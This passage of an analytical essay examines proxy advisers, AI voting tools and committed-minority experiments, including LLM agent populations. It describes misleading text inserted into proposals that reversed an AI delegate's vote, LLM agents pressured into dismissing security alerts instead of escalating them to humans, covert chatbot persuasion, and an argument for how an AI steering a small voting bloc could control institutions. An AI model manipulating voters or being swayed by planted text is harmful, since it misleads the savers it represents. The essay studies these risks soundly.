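Malenko and Shen used a cutoff that ISS applied in 2010 and 2011, when it looked more closely at a company's pay if its share returns fell below a certain level. Companies just below that level were almost the same as those just above it, but were more likely to get a negative recommendation. If they also got less support, the recommendation was probably the reason. This is stronger evidence that ISS changed votes, but it applies only to companies near the cutoff. At many of these companies, it may have been unclear whether the pay was justified, which would give investors more reason to rely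 on advice.

Both estimates could therefore be right. An adviser may move a quarter of the votes on a technical question about pay and far fewer when shareholders have their own opinions about the directors.

Newer evidence suggests that part of what looks like influence is agreement. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) had Llama, Meta's language model, recommend votes on shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021, based on each proposal, its sponsor's argument and the board's reply. Proposals that the model favoured got more support from shareholders, even after Lee and Souther accounted for the recommendations of ISS and management. The same was true of funds that had departed from ISS's recommendations on more than 5 percent of their votes.

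The shareholders could not have been following Llama, because they voted before Lee and Souther ran it. They must have been responding to something in the proposals, or in the companies, that the model's recommendations also reflected. The result shows that shareholders' votes contain judgements that ISS's recommendations do not account for, but it does not measure how many votes ISS changes.

### Who influences the advisers

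The guidelines ISS publishes for its recommendations leave more room for judgement than they once did. Lee and Souther found that in 2021 nearly 45 percent of its guidelines on shareholder proposals called for a case-by-case decision, up from less than 15 percent in earlier years. When they gave Llama the guidelines, the model's recommendations matched those of ISS on 75 percent of proposals, and the match was closest where the guidelines were most specific. ISS sometimes opposed proposals of a type it had promised to support without exception.

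When a company disclosed hiring a governance consultant, ISS was more likely to oppose a proposal that the model would have supported under ISS's own guidelines. ISS also sells consulting services to companies, although it says it keeps this business separate from its recommendations. Lee and Souther do not claim that consultants caused the difference. Companies that hire consultants may also lobby in other ways, and the disclosures usually do not name the consultant.

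A company that persuades a few people at the proxy adviser ISS can gain the votes of many investors without persuading the investors themselves. The same risk arises whenever many people rely on one source for their decisions, so it matters who can influence that source as well as who follows it.

Political pressure on the advisers increased in December 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to review the rules on proxy advice. Florida and Texas had already taken action against the two firms. According to ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*, Glass Lewis plans to stop giving all its clients the same recommendation, because American and European investors increasingly want different things. If clients choose from several sets of advice, the bloc of votes that follows Glass Lewis's advice will split into smaller ones.

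SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in a speech that investment managers remain responsible for their votes when they use a proxy adviser (EconoTimes, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*, 2026). A manager who accepts voting authority must investigate enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. The same duty presumably applies when a voting recommendation comes from an AI system.

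### What people still decide at JPMorgan

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business told staff that it would stop using outside data and recommendations for votes at American companies. It would instead use Proxy IQ, an in-house AI tool that analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings (Saini 2026, *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*). The tool gives recommendations to the portfolio managers who run the bank's funds (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues 2026, *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*).

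People still set the voting rules at J.P. Morgan Asset Management. Committees of senior staff approve them every year, according to the firm's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026). Some rules determine the vote in advance, and an administrator has to review any proposed departure from them. Votes on executive pay, mergers, contested elections and many shareholder proposals are decided case by case. The administrator chooses which of these to send to portfolio managers and which to settle based on the firm's past practice.

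Each team of portfolio managers at JPMorgan may also vote its own clients' shares differently from the others, so the firm does not have to vote as a single bloc. But for American companies, the teams review only research from inside the firm. Teams that read the same analysis may reach the same conclusion, even though they are free to depart from it.

Outside firms still process JPMorgan's votes, and the bank lets them decide how to vote for some index portfolios and where it has a conflict of interest. The bank replaced its source of advice on American companies with an AI system, but people kept the authority to decide.

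Will Goodwin of the voting technology company Tumelo told IPE, a publication for pension investors, that thousands of shareholder meetings take place within a few weeks and that research sometimes arrives only days before a meeting. Someone who has to approve hundreds of voting recommendations in those few weeks will probably accept most of them. Rob Hardy, who used to run stewardship at JPMorgan's asset manager, thinks AI could help with routine votes but worries that firms will use it to cut staff. He suggests that clients ask which votes are automatic, which ones a person always reviews, and what triggers a review.

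Wells Fargo's wealth management division has also left ISS for an internal voting system. Daly has called AI a "compelling opportunity" for managers and a possible answer to the proxy advisers' dominance. Whether it reduces that dominance depends on what the AI systems recommend and how many different systems investors use.

### Four chatbots in boardroom contests

In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati describe a test by their communications firm, Kekst CNC. The firm asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity how to vote in contested board elections from 2023 to 2025, and repeated the same queries at different times and from different places.

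| Who recommended or won | Percentage of contests that favoured management |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 23 |
| Perplexity | 41 |
| Average of the four chatbots | 37 |
| Glass Lewis | 55 |
| ISS | 56 |
| Actual results | 59 |

The remaining recommendations favoured the activist's candidates or a mix of candidates from both sides. Because the average was 37 percent, ChatGPT and Claude must both have been close to Perplexity's 41 percent, so Gemini was the outlier. If each chatbot gave one answer per contest, Gemini and Perplexity must have disagreed in at least 18 percent of contests. They may have disagreed in many more, because two advisers can support management equally often but in different contests.

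In 38 percent of the contests, a single chatbot also changed its recommendation at least once when the firm repeated the query. This inconsistency is a serious fault in an adviser, but it makes the chatbot's users less likely to vote as a bloc. Suppose people who cast 10 percent of the votes all ask the same chatbot and follow its advice. The activist gains a lead of 10 points if the chatbot tells all of them to support the activist, but only 2 points if it tells six in ten to support the activist and the rest to support management.

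Kekst CNC advises companies and activists in these contests, so it benefits commercially if they believe they need a new strategy for AI. It also ran the test after the contests were over, and the chatbots may have found articles about the results. The low support for management is therefore better evidence of how these chatbots answered questions about past contests than of how they would affect a live one. Newer versions may answer differently.

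The sources the chatbots used matter to anyone who wants to influence the chatbots. Press releases made up nearly a third of all citations, while leading news publications made up only 6 percent. A company or an activist can issue as many press releases as it likes, and Estin and colleagues suggest studying whether to "flood the zone" with them.

### Whether AI systems repeat ISS

More than half of the chatbots' answers cited a recommendation by ISS or Glass Lewis as a deciding factor, making it the most common reason given. An investor who stops using ISS and asks a chatbot instead may therefore still get some of ISS's opinion, without knowing it or paying for it.

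But the chatbots cannot simply have been copying ISS. ISS supported management in 56 percent of the contests and the chatbots did so in 37 percent on average, so at least about a fifth of their recommendations must have differed from ISS's. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (2026), Kekst CNC's own summary of the work, also concludes that AI does not just reproduce the advisers' methods. A chatbot may cite ISS when ISS supports its conclusion and rely on other arguments when ISS does not.

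Lee and Souther's results support the same conclusion. Llama agreed with ISS on 71.7 percent of shareholder proposals without the guidelines, and adding them raised the figure by only about three points. Most of the agreement came from the proposals themselves or from what the model learned in training, which may have included ISS's published policies.

Someone who wants an AI system to repeat ISS's recommendations can get much closer. Hall gave one of Anthropic's Claude models instructions based on ISS's principles and compared its recommendations with ISS's on 35 proposals, finding that they agreed on more than 90 percent. The sample is small, and modest changes to the instructions noticeably changed the rate of agreement. Still, the exercise shows that whoever writes the instructions can decide how far the system follows ISS.

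An AI system with a different objective can disagree with ISS most of the time. Bakker, Couvert and colleagues built one for *The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026). It combines three kinds of machine-learning model, trained on past votes, to predict how a company's share price will react if a proposal passes and if it fails. It then recommends the result with the better predicted reaction.

Bakker and colleagues used only close votes, because investors usually foresee a one-sided result and the share price already reflects it. They tested the final system on votes from 2020 to 2024. After adjusting for market movements, a company's shares did about 1 percentage point better over three days when the result matched the system's recommendation than when it did not. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $100 million. Profitability and sales also grew faster over the following year.

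Shareholders had voted the way the system recommended in 53 percent of cases, only slightly more often than if they had voted at random. Glass Lewis agreed with the system in 50 percent of cases and ISS in only 28 percent. The figures for the two advisers are less certain because Bakker and colleagues had to use recommendations that another researcher had inferred from institutions' voting records.

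The 1-point gain is impressive, but it comes from votes in which hardly anyone followed the system. If most investors did, there would be few close votes, and share prices would adjust before the meeting. Three-day returns are also a narrow goal. Bakker and colleagues present the recommendations as a benchmark for company value and do not claim that every shareholder should vote on that basis.

This system was less favourable to shareholders' proposals than ISS was, while Kekst CNC's chatbots were more favourable than ISS to activists' candidates. These results don't contradict each other, because the votes were of different kinds, but they suggest that AI systems have no common political leaning that would make them all vote together. Their recommendations depend on their training, their instructions and what they read.

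That is some protection against a single AI bloc, but it could weaken as investors settle on a few products. Estin and colleagues expect most small and midsize institutions to use public chatbots because they cannot afford a system like JPMorgan's, and expect the large managers' own tools to run on a handful of underlying models. Hall imagines three systems controlling 80 percent of proxy votes within five years, with companies and activists studying each one to learn which wording it favours. This is a guess, but the market for proxy advice already shows that investors may settle on only two suppliers.

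### An AI representative for each saver

AI could instead spread decisions more widely. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose giving each saver in a fund an AI representative that learns their preferences and votes accordingly. A holder of 100 shares would no longer have to read the proxy statement, so rational apathy would be much less of an obstacle. The representative could also reflect views that no policy on a menu covers, such as general support for climate proposals with an exception for the saver's own industry.

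The representative would estimate the probability that its saver would support a proposal, and the fund would weight each estimate by the saver's investment. Suppose a fund has three savers, who own 50, 30 and 20 percent of it, and their representatives estimate the probabilities at 90, 40 and 20 percent. The fund's estimated support is then

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.61.

The fund could cast 61 percent of its votes for the proposal and the rest against it, or cast all of them with the majority. The second option would turn the savers back into a bloc, because a 61 to 39 split among them would have the same effect on the vote as unanimous support.

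Fulay and colleagues think that a representative might eventually vote as its saver would after studying the question properly. They warn that models may predict the views of some groups less accurately than others, and that people may lose interest in decisions they no longer have to make. The proposal also leaves out discussion among shareholders, which might change their minds. It is a research plan, which Fulay and colleagues had not yet tested on real shareholder votes.

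They also describe such representatives as "incorruptible", but Hall's experience is a good reason to doubt that. Hall gave an AI delegate an account of his views on corporate governance and a difficult proposal about Microsoft's AI business. It recommended the vote he would have chosen, for the reasons he would have given. Hall then added misleading text to the proposal, and the delegate recommended the opposite vote, although neither his views nor the proposed action had changed.

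The version built on ISS's principles was harder to mislead, but Hall still reversed its recommendation on a proposal at Disney. In both cases the added text contained false or unsupported claims about which large investors backed the proposal. A human reader might believe such claims too, but many people might use the same model, so text that misleads one delegate could mislead many at once.

Hall's experiment shows that a delegate can fail its owner, but he tried only a few proposals and gives no failure rate. He found that recent models often recognise this kind of manipulation, and he doubts that a real proposal could include such text without anyone noticing.

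Even rare failures could matter, because mistakes that AI delegates share do not cancel out the way the separate mistakes of many voters do. Suppose a million savers have delegates that run on the same model, and a misleading passage changes the delegates' recommendations on a proposal for a tenth of the savers' votes. Support for the proposal moves by 10 percentage points, as it would if one holder with a tenth of the votes had changed sides. A hidden bias in the model could have the same effect without any misleading text.

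Using several different models would reduce this risk, unless the same text misled them all. Hall recommends warning users when a small change in wording would reverse the advice, and designing delegates to judge a proposal by what it requires instead of by who is said to support it. He still uses his own delegate for advice, but he no longer plans to let it vote unsupervised.

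## Experiments on committed minorities

AI delegates that share a mistake can swing a vote without influencing anyone who does not use them. A small group can also gain influence by changing what other people do. A committed minority is a subset of a group whose members all hold the same position and never change it. Its critical fraction is the smallest share of the group at which it brings the rest to its position in at least half of trials.

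Experiments on committed minorities study how a small group changes other people's minds, rather than how it outvotes them. Penrose's bloc of 100 usually wins when 10,000 others vote at random, because those votes split almost evenly. In the experiments, everyone outside the minority starts out agreeing on the opposite position, so the same 100 people would lose every vote unless they changed the minds of nearly half of the others.

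### How the naming game works

Most of this research uses the naming game, in which players meet in pairs and try to use the same word for something. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, studied a version with two words, A and B. Each player keeps a list that contains A, B or both, and every encounter follows the same steps:

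1. The computer picks a speaker and a listener at random.
2. The speaker says a word from his or her list, choosing at random if there are two.
3. If the listener's list already has that word, both players delete the other word.
4. If it does not, the listener adds the word.

Committed players always say A and never change their lists, while all the others start with only B. A player who hears A for the first time then has both words. If that player next agrees with someone on A, B is removed from the list, and if they agree on B, A is removed. A small committed minority therefore keeps producing players with both words, but the majority returns most of them to B.

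In a very large group, uncommitted players who pick up A stop returning to B once the committed players exceed 9.79 percent of the group. Just below that level, about 65 percent of all players still use only B, 16 percent use both words, and 10 percent are uncommitted players who use only A. With slightly more committed players, everybody ends up using A alone.

A finite group always reaches A eventually, but below the threshold the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of players, and above it only logarithmically. In Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Minority Rules* (2011), a press release about the result, one of the researchers compared the wait below the threshold to the age of the universe and said that above 10 percent "the idea spreads like flame". He also saw a similar process in the revolutions in Tunisia and Egypt. That comparison goes well beyond the model, which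 Xie and colleagues considered best suited to opinions that people lose little by changing.

The 10 percent figure also depends on the details of the model. Baronchelli's *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a range of 10 to 40 percent for naming games in which some people are more committed than others. *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012) uses a different model, in which people on a grid respond to their neighbours. Even a committed 1 percent had a marked effect in that model, and the results did not confirm that a minority needs at least 10 percent to influence the whole group significantly.

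### Ten groups of people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test with human players, reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face. In each round, two players who could not identify each other typed a name for it, gaining 10 cents if the names matched and losing 10 cents if they did not. Nobody was rewarded for agreement across the whole group, but every group soon settled on one name.

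The committed members then typed a different name, such as "Mary", until the game ended. They made up less than 25 percent of five groups and at least 25 percent of the other five.

| Committed members | Groups | Other players who used the new name by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 21 percent or less | 5 | 6 percent on average |
| 25 to 27 percent | 4 | 72 to 100 percent |
| 31 percent | 1 | Everyone |

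In one pair of groups, a single additional committed member made the difference between failure and success. The results place the threshold for this game between 21 and 25 percent, but each group was tested with only one size of committed minority, and there were only five groups on each side of the threshold. Centola and colleagues did not expect the threshold to be 25 percent in every setting.

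Centola and colleagues had predicted a tipping point of about 24 percent. Their model differs from Xie and colleagues' only in how players choose a word, according to *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). In the earlier model, a player who has heard A once will say it half the time. Centola and colleagues assumed that people use whichever word they have met most often in their last dozen or so encounters, and this rule correctly predicted about 80 percent of the participants' choices.

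A player who remembers 12 encounters must have met the new word in at least seven of them for it to be the more common one. If 10 percent of a large group is committed and everyone else still uses the old word, only about one player in 20,000 will have met it that often at any moment. At 25 percent, about one in 70 will have, and each player who converts makes further conversions more likely. Longer memories make players harder to convert, and with a memory of 100 encounters, the critical fraction in the simulations rises to about 40 percent.

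In Centola and colleagues' simulations, the critical fraction stayed at 24.2 percent as group size rose from 1,000 to 100,000 people. Penrose's bloc, by contrast, needs a smaller share of a larger electorate, because the other voters choose at random and their votes tend to cancel out. Choices don't cancel out this way when everyone outside the minority starts with the same habit.

*Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) finds that the more opinions the uncommitted members of a group start with, the smaller a committed minority has to be to win them over. This is the closest parallel in these models to dispersed ownership. It suggests that an institution with a thousand members who disagree in many ways may be easier for a minority to win over than one with a thousand members who agree, even though both are equally dispersed by headcount.

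### Groups of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play the naming game with one another. Each group had 24 copies of one model, or 48 for Llama 3 70B. The agents chose between two letters, Q and M, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. They could see their last few encounters but were not told that they belonged to a larger group.

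The critical fraction ranged from 2 percent, a single agent among 48, to 67 percent, a majority. Much of the variation came from which letter the group was already using. When the agents started with no history, they settled on one letter (the strong convention) more often than the other (the weak convention). A few committed agents could move a group from the weak convention to the strong one, but moving it the other way took many more. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned the weak convention without any committed agents.

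Testing one agent alone would not have revealed this preference. On its first move, Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The preference appeared by the third encounter, because the model treated the two letters differently when it had a mixed record of successes and failures.

Critics objected that the models might be repeating descriptions of such experiments from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers the objection but concedes that more work is needed. The published literature would lead anyone to expect the agents to reach agreement, but not to expect critical fractions of 2 and 67 percent, so the objection is more persuasive for the first finding than for the second.

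### The network and the minority's place in it

In all these experiments, any player could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They simulated 10,000 agents at a time, using tables of how often each of four models chooses each word after every possible recent history rather than running the models live. They ran 200 trials for each committed fraction and defined the critical fraction as the smallest that changed the group's choice in half of them. The eleven pairs of words included "he" and "she", and "old" and "young".

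The next table gives the median critical fraction, in percent, for randomly placed committed agents. It covers two cases, one where every agent can meet every other and one where each agent has four fixed partners.

| Model | Weak convention, all can meet | Weak convention, four partners | Strong convention, all can meet | Strong convention, four partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 24 | 31 |
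| GPT-4o | 10 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | 23 | 7 | 44 | 42 |
| Phi-4 | 26 | 10 | 29 | 13 |

Limiting agents to four partners made most groups' conventions easier to overturn, by more than half in Phi-4's case. But it made Llama's strong conventions harder to overturn, so sparse networks are not always more fragile.

The minority's position in the network had a more consistent effect. Passaro and colleagues compared a network in which some agents, called hubs, had far more connections than most with one in which connections were spread more evenly.

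| Position of the committed agents | Median critical fraction, network with hubs | Median critical fraction, more even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected places | 3 percent | 6 percent |
| Random places | 16 percent | 13 percent |
| Least-connected places | 35 percent | 15 percent |

The critical fraction fell or stayed the same when the committed agents were moved from the least-connected places to random ones, and from random places to the best-connected ones. This is because an agent with more connections takes part in more encounters. In the network with hubs, the best-connected agents took part in nearly 13 times as many as the least-connected. A minority's share of the members can therefore be a poor measure of its share of what the others hear.

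Results varied widely around these medians. In 15 combinations of model, words and network, the agents abandoned the existing convention even when none of them were committed. In 27 others, the convention held until at least 95 percent of the agents were committed. All four models are well behind today's best, so the exact percentages are unlikely to apply to current systems.

### Why some groups turn back

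Players in the naming game earn points for matching, so it is not surprising that they conform. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied conformity without that reward. They repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the opinions of all the others, and asked which of two opinions it wanted to support. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

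The agents conformed anyway. Let *m* be the lead of the first opinion, so that *m* is 0.4 when 70 percent support it and 30 percent oppose it. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]}.

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* is its own leaning towards the first opinion. When β is 2 and the agent has no leaning, it joins a 70 percent majority 83 percent of the time. If it leans against the majority by 0.2, it still joins 69 percent of the time.

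The same equations give the critical fraction for a committed minority. With β at 2, it is about 16 percent of the whole group if the other agents have no leaning, about 4 percent if they lean by 0.2 towards the minority's opinion, and about 28 percent if they lean against it by the same amount. A modest difference in the agents' existing preferences thus changes the critical fraction about sevenfold.

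Some groups kept their new position after the committed agents had left. On a question about gender and biological sex, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 committed agents (41 percent of the total) to 50 ordinary ones. The ordinary agents adopted the new position and kept it. On renewable energy, even 225 committed agents among 50 ordinary ones had no lasting effect, because the model's own preference was too strong.

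Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, found no lasting change. Their agents, usually 12 copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, decided in pairs whether to escalate a security alert to a human or dismiss it, and the instructions rewarded matching decisions. The alert in the main experiment was borderline. Committed agents always dismissed the alert.

| Committed agents out of 12 | How often the others dismissed the alert |
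|---|---|
| 0 | 53 percent |
| 3 | 61 percent |
| 4 | 63 percent |
| 6 | 69 percent |

The dismissal rate rose gradually. Magistrali and Shani also counted a group as captured when at least three quarters of the other agents dismissed the alert for three consecutive rounds. With six committed agents, all eight groups met this test within 60 rounds, but so did one of eight groups with no committed agents. The results do not establish a critical fraction. After fresh agents replaced the committed ones, average behaviour returned close to its original level, whether the pressure had lasted five rounds or thirty.

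Both results make sense if lasting change requires amplification, meaning that when the share of the group dismissing alerts rises by 10 percentage points, each agent becomes more than 10 points more likely to dismiss them. A small shift can then grow until the group settles in a new position. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, this is possible only if β is above 1. Magistrali and Shani measured at most about a 9-point response to a 10-point rise, so the shift faded once the pressure stopped. That is close to the 10-point threshold, and their margin of error includes values above it, so a somewhat more conformist model might not have recovered.

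### A few AI participants among people

Experiments in which a few AI participants sway a group of people are very rare. The closest is by Centola and colleagues. A review, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), describes their committed members as computer bots, and the human players could not tell them from anyone else. In that sense, software has already changed a convention in groups that were about three quarters human.

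But these bots only typed the same name over and over. They did not argue, answer objections or adapt to each player, so the experiment shows the effect of persistence, not of anything specific to AI. The players had also never agreed to take advice from a machine, and might have behaved differently if they had known they were facing several bots.

In 2024, Flint Ashery and colleagues proposed mixed groups of people and language models as a next step. Two years later, Passaro and colleagues cited a critical fraction of 25 percent for human groups and a range of 2 to 67 percent for AI groups, but gave none for mixed groups. Neither figure can be applied to mixed groups, because people may remember more than five encounters, care more about the question, or discount an opinion once they suspect that a machine holds it.

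### From choosing a name to choosing a policy

The larger difficulty is that players in a naming game want to agree. A player in Centola and colleagues' experiment had no stake in whether the face was called Mary. Once more than half of the people a player met were using the new name, the player earned more money by switching to it.

A preference for the old name raises the threshold for switching. If a match on the old name is worth twice as much as a match on the new one, a player should switch only after meeting the new name more than two thirds of the time. Centola and colleagues simulated this case and found that a committed minority could still succeed. But even in this case, both sides would rather agree on the name they like less than fail to agree.

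Shareholders get no such reward for matching others' votes. Small holders gain just as much from a better board however they voted, and lose nothing by disagreeing with the majority. A committed minority of shareholders therefore cannot penalize disagreement as a player's partners can. It has to persuade the others, or rely on people who copy a popular position because they have not studied the question.

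Policy votes also tend to have committed people on both sides. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* (Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues, 2012) extended the naming game to two committed groups with opposite opinions. Full agreement is then impossible, but most of the uncommitted players can still change sides. Adding opponents to the 2011 equations raises the threshold from just under 10 percent to about 11 percent if 5 percent of the players are committed to the old word, and to about 13 percent if 10 percent are. Committed opposition alone is therefore a weaker defence than one might expect. The uncommitted players in this model still have no interests of their own.

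The experiments with language models suggest that independent reasons matter more. When Magistrali and Shani gave their agents an explicit rule against dismissing an alert with a missing record, six committed agents out of 12 hardly moved the other six, who dismissed the alert about 1 percent of the time, or 5 percent if the committed agents also gave arguments. Similarly, De Marzo and colleagues' agents returned to renewable energy as soon as the pressure ended. A shareholder who knows that a merger would cost her money has at least as good a reason to resist.

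The results should transfer best to decisions in which reaching agreement matters more than which option is chosen, such as which technical standard to adopt or what to call a new kind of risk. Some votes are similar because people gain by being on the winning side. Standard Oil of Indiana's employees had to sign their proxies in 1929, so they had reason to consider who was likely to win as well as whom they preferred. A secret ballot would have removed their reason to consider the likely winner without changing anyone's opinion of Rockefeller or Stewart.

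## Does dispersion lower the influence an AI would need?

An AI system could steer an institution by advising some of the people who vote in it. If the other voters are scattered, the mathematics of voting power suggests that the system could succeed with far fewer than half of the votes. The argument has five premises:

1. Many institutions act on the combined choices or defaults of many people.
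2. Those people are scattered and seldom organise.
3. One AI system, or many copies of it, could move a share of their choices the same way.
4. That share would hold together behind one aim.
5. The other people would not notice and combine against it.

If all five premises are true, the share of choices an AI system needs to direct is well below half. That conclusion does not appear in any of their sources, so the argument as a whole is a reconstruction.

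Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people partly because people vote, choose what to buy and supply labour, which is close to the premise about combined choices. Means argued that shareholders are scattered and seldom organise, but extending this to voters and AI users is a further inference. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describe a widely shared fear that a company could use its chatbot to steer what millions of people believe, though their own experiment mostly counts against it. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, explains why many AI systems might turn against people at the same time and what would deter them, but he had in mind systems that run factories and enforce the law, not chatbots that advise voters.

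### How a tenth of the votes could win

In a hypothetical election, 30 percent of voters consult the same AI assistant, and a third of those follow its recommendation, so the assistant directs 10 percent of the vote. The other 90 percent of voters split 45 to 55 against the side it recommends. That gives the recommended side another 40.5 percent of all votes, and it wins with 50.5 percent.

If the followers had voted like everyone else, the side would have received 45 percent. The assistant therefore added 5.5 percentage points to the side's share, not 10, because some of the followers would have voted that way anyway.

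The victory is fragile, as small changes to the example show.

| Change to the example | Vote for the assistant's side |
|---|---|
| No change | 50.5 percent |
| The other voters split 44 to 56 against it | 49.6 percent |
| One follower in ten stops following and votes like the others | 49.95 percent |
| A rival assistant directs an opposing 10 percent | 46 percent |
| A second assistant directs another 10 percent to the same side | 56 percent |

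A rival smaller than the first assistant could defeat it. An opposing bloc of just over 1 percent of the votes would be enough here.

### Where a small bloc has a large effect

The 10 percent bloc decides the whole result because the side with the majority wins everything. Company elections, referendums and union ballots work this way, but many other institutions respond to people's choices roughly in proportion. If an AI shopping assistant moves 10 percent of a market's sales to one brand, the brand gains only those sales, however scattered the other customers are. Kulveit and colleagues rightly count consumer choice alongside voting as a way for people to influence society, and note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, but dispersion does not turn a small share of that spending into control.

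In institutions where one person gives the orders, other people's choices still matter, though nobody tallies them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate.

The premise that people seldom organise fits shareholders better than it fits voters in national elections. Political parties spend years organising voters, and they give opponents of any bloc a candidate and a reason to turn out. Party loyalty and national news also make votes move together, which makes a small bloc less secure. Suppose the other voters in the example still lean 55 to 45 against the assistant on average, but with a shared swing of 10 percentage points. The bloc, with a tenth of the votes, then raises its side's chance of winning from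 about 31 percent to about 52 percent, which is a large effect for its size but far from control.

The argument therefore applies best to votes without parties or much publicity, such as those at most shareholder meetings, professional associations and cooperatives.

### Few people ask AI how to vote

The least realistic number in the example is the 30 percent who consult one assistant. In a Pew Research Center survey, 8 percent of American adults said in October 2026 that they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). According to a news report on the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), two fifths of these users wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, which works out to about 3 percent of adults.

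If all of them voted and followed the same assistant, and the other voters split 45 to 55 against it, its side would lose with 46.8 percent of the vote. If only a third of them followed it, the bloc would be about 1 percent of the electorate and could decide an election only if the other voters split more evenly than about 49.5 to 50.5. In practice these people use several competing chatbots, so each one's bloc would be even smaller.

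Records of conversations give even lower figures. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with its Claude models in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5 percent were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that only 3 percent of political conversations end in advice or a recommendation.

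Voters' discomfort with chatbot advice and chatbots' refusals to give it keep these numbers down. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 American adults, 63 percent were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. The marketing company Evertune asked six AI products, including ChatGPT and Gemini, whom to vote for, and none named a candidate.

A chatbot can still name a candidate when the question is worded differently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude for strategic options to keep a Republican out of the final round of the mayoral election. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of another candidate she was considering. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* points out that many more people may read AI-written summaries at the top of a search page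 without deciding to consult a chatbot.

### What persuasion experiments found

People who do discuss politics with an AI system often change their views. In experiments with British adults, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Early systems could not match professional debaters, but AI now persuades people better than human experts do in text conversations, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

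AI can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had leading models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. In two experiments, people who talked to the persuasive AI were 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral.

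Most of that effect came from people who already supported the cause. In an election, an AI system might therefore gain more by getting supporters to vote than by converting opponents. Suppose 45 percent of an electorate support a side, 55 percent oppose it, and half of each group normally votes. The side wins if turnout among its supporters rises above about 61 percent while its opponents' turnout stays the same. A 12.8-point increase would be enough, but only if nearly nine in ten supporters had the conversation and it affected voting as much as it affected signing petitions.

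Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and warn that it may be hard to get so many people to engage outside a paid survey. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot for people to use for their own purposes and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation.

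Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. The covert persuasion shifted support for payments of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by an estimated 21. The 1-point estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The chatbot found few chances to argue, raising the subject in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the participants it was trying to persuade never encountered the subject. But participants whose conversations offered more openings heard more arguments and were no more persuaded. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a whole conversation on the subject.

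In the worked example, the assistant's side starts at 45 percent. If an open conversation moves support by 21 points, at least about a quarter of voters would need to have one for that side to win. If covert persuasion moves support by 1 point, it would not be enough even if every voter used the chatbot, though Velez and colleagues acknowledge that it could tip a very close election. A determined company might also achieve a larger effect than they did, because they changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade.

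### How often people follow advice

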